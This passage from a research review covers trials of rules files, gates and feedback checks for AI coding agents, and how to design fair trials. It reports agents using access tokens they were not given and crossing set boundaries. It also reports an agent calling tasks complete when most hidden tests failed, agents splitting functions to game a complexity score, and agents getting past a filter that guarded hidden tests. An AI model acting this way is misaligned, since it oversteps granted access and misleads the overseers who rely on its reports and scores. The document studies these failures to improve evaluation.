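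These counts can't show whether the file changes what agents do. Dhuri planned to run both the no-file arm and the rules-file arm with and without the gate. A mistake in the run script left the gate on every time, so nobody knows how often these agents would have crossed a boundary without enforcement. Only the agents with the neutral file ran without the gate, and 4 of their 60 runs crossed a boundary. Even without the mistake, 15 runs per arm at each boundary would have been too few to reach a verdict under the study's own rules. A secondary measure gives weak evidence that the file matters. In all five relevant OpenCode runs without the file, an access token that the agent had found in the project, and hadn't been given for the task, reached the service. With the file, no such token reached the service in any of the five runs, although the gate blocked one attempt to use one.

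The clearest result came from ordinary programming tasks. Dhuri scored these with hidden tests, which the agents couldn't read:

| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode (DeepSeek) | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex CLI lost almost a third of its score because two rules conflicted. Under one rule, code that handles repeatable requests must require a unique key with each request, so that sending the request twice has no extra effect. The other rule was to implement exactly what the task specified. The tasks didn't mention such keys, but Codex CLI required them in 6 of its 12 applications, so the hidden tests, which never sent a key, failed. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported the task complete although fewer than half the hidden tests passed.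 These steps came from only four applications, because each later step built on the same mistake.

Codex CLI had some reason to read the rule this way, since the file also instructed agents to choose the strictest reading of any ambiguous requirement. A blocking check made from the same line could have caused the same failure in the other three agents. ContextCov's policy of reading unclear rules strictly carries this risk.

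Dhuri's experience with automatic scoring is also a warning for ContextCov's trial. Dhuri's defect checkers raised 11 alarms on the code written without a file, 6 on the code written with the rules, and 14 on the code from the neutral arm. Dhuri read all 31 without knowing which arm they came from, and every one was false. The agents had made none of the mistakes that the checkers looked for, so the file could not have prevented any. Without that review, the drop from 11 alarms to 6 would have suggested that the file prevented almost half the defects.

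### Other trials of feedback

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) has a better control than Sharma's study. After each turn that changed code, one group of agents received a list of functions whose cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, exceeded six. A control group got the same instructions equally often but no measurements. This control shows how much of the effect comes from just interrupting the agent and asking for simpler code.

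The main measure was how much of a program's complexity sits in functions with a score above ten. Each function *f* has complexity *c* and *n* lines, and the measure is:

E = (sum of *c*√*n* over functions with *c* > 10) / (sum of *c*√*n* over all functions)

On a benchmark called SlopCodeBench, where agents extend their own code over several stages, the results were:

| Model | Reminder only | Reminder and complexity report |
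|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | 0.002 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | 0.001 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | 0.004 |

For Haiku, the reminder lowered the measure by 0.383, and the reports lowered it by only another 0.045. In a trial without the reminder group, both reductions would have seemed to come from the reports.

The measure can improve without the program becoming simpler. A function with ten yes-or-no decisions has a complexity of 11. If an agent splits it into two functions with five decisions each, each has a complexity of 6, and neither counts towards the formula's numerator. When Chapados and colleagues merged functions used only once back into the code that called them, only 8 to 18% of the improvement on this benchmark remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. Some of the simplification was real, since the total number of branches fell by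 14 to 21% for the same three models. But a team that replaced R6, "Keep the code clean", with a limit on complexity should still expect agents to split a lot of functions.

Combining the complexity reports with reports on untested lines had no detectable effect on hidden tests for any single model. On average, scores on SlopCodeBench fell by 1.7 percentage points, which chance could explain. Counting missing results as zero increased the drop to 4.0 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance, so the combined reports may slightly lower scores.

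*ZORO* (2026) reports larger gains for rules about how agents work than for rules about code. With its controls, agents followed 87% of the process rules, up from 35% without them, and 75% of the coding rules, up from 59%. They completed about as many features either way. The larger gain for process rules agrees with the evidence that many violations never show up in a commit. Agents can also infer many coding rules from the existing code, which leaves less room for controls to improve compliance.

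Not every trial showed an effect. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), which describes agents that rebuild existing applications from a specification, found almost no difference between OpenCode runs with and without a hook on the same task. This may be because a hook changes nothing if the agent never attempts what the hook forbids. The comparison wasn't possible in Claude Code because the helper agents that did the work never loaded the hooks of the folder they worked in, so both groups would have run without a hook.

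### Designing a fair trial

A fair trial needs rules that maintainers wrote for their own projects. Generated files like Sharma's tend to repeat what linters and build scripts already enforce, and they may affect agents differently. Voria and colleagues interpret Gloaguen and colleagues' results as also suggesting a difference. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) used 86 suitable tasks from ten repositories that already had an instruction file at the time. It ran each task three times and averaged the results, which reduces the influence of lucky runs.

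The trial needs at least three groups: agents with the file only, agents with the file and a general reminder to follow it, and agents with the file and the checks. The reminder group should get as many rounds as the group with checks. *Loop Engineering* (2026) proposes an experiment with eight combinations that vary the feedback from code analysis, the stated goal and the way the agent decides what to do next. That design can separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of telling the agent to fix every new warning, but it needs many more runs, and the paper reports no results for it.

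Scoring has to be independent of the feedback. For each rule, two people can write a check from the maintainer's wording without seeing each other's code. One check gives the agents feedback, and the other is withheld from them and used for scoring. Both people could still misread the rule in the same way, so the maintainer should also judge a sample of changes, including some that passed, without knowing which group they came from.

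Wynter used a scorer separate from the commercial checker, and also tested whether the repaired code compiled and kept its feature. With the checker's findings, Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 86% of the faulty changes according to the scorer, but only 69% when the code also had to compile and keep its feature. Without the findings, the figures were 28% and 26%.

Compliance also needs a separate score for each rule. *Harness-IF* (2026) scored 256 rules individually and found that all 12 models did worse on rules that go against their habits. An average over every rule would hide this, because easy rules that agents already follow raise both groups' scores.

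Agents must not be able to read the hidden tests or the held-out checks. In one of Chapados and colleagues' benchmarks, agents routinely got past a simple filter meant to block access to such material. Operating-system isolation stopped every attempt in the other two benchmarks.

To count false blocks, the trial should also run the checks silently in the file-only group and record what they would have blocked. A reviewer can then judge the alarms from both groups in one mixed set. The trial also needs tasks where the right response is to do nothing. Wynter included five correct changes for this purpose. Agents reviewing them without the checker usually edited the code anyway, while agents with the checker, which found no problems, left it alone. For the booking application, a good test would be a task where an exception applies, such as adding a package that developers can install only with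 npm.

A trial should report success, violations and false blocks for each group, along with the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule. Violations alone would be misleading, because a check that refused every commit would score perfectly on them.

The researchers should publish their planned comparisons before the trial starts, as Dhuri did, and then test the whole procedure on a few tasks. Dhuri's published plan didn't prevent the error in the run script, but checking the gate's logs after a short trial run would have shown that the gate was on in groups where it should have been off.

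The trial also needs enough tasks to detect an effect. If the true effect on resolved issues were the 4.3 points that Sharma observed, and the two groups' results differed on the same share of tasks as they did there, a trial would need about 430 tasks for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. With the correction for three comparisons, it would need about 570. Both estimates are for independent tasks, so a trial that draws most of its tasks from two projects needs more.

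A single team can't run anything that big, but it can still measure a rule that agents break often. The booking application's team could randomly assign 60 tasks, half with the R4 monitor and half without, and run the full test suite on a clean copy of each commit. Counting untested commits wouldn't help, because the monitor blocks them. If the tests fail after 8 of the 30 tasks without the monitor and 1 of the 30 with it, a difference that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. R3 is harder to measure because agents break it less often. Even if agents broke R3 in 4 of 30 tasks without the check and in none of the 30 with it, a difference that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time. For R3, the team would learn more from replaying old commits than from running its own trial.
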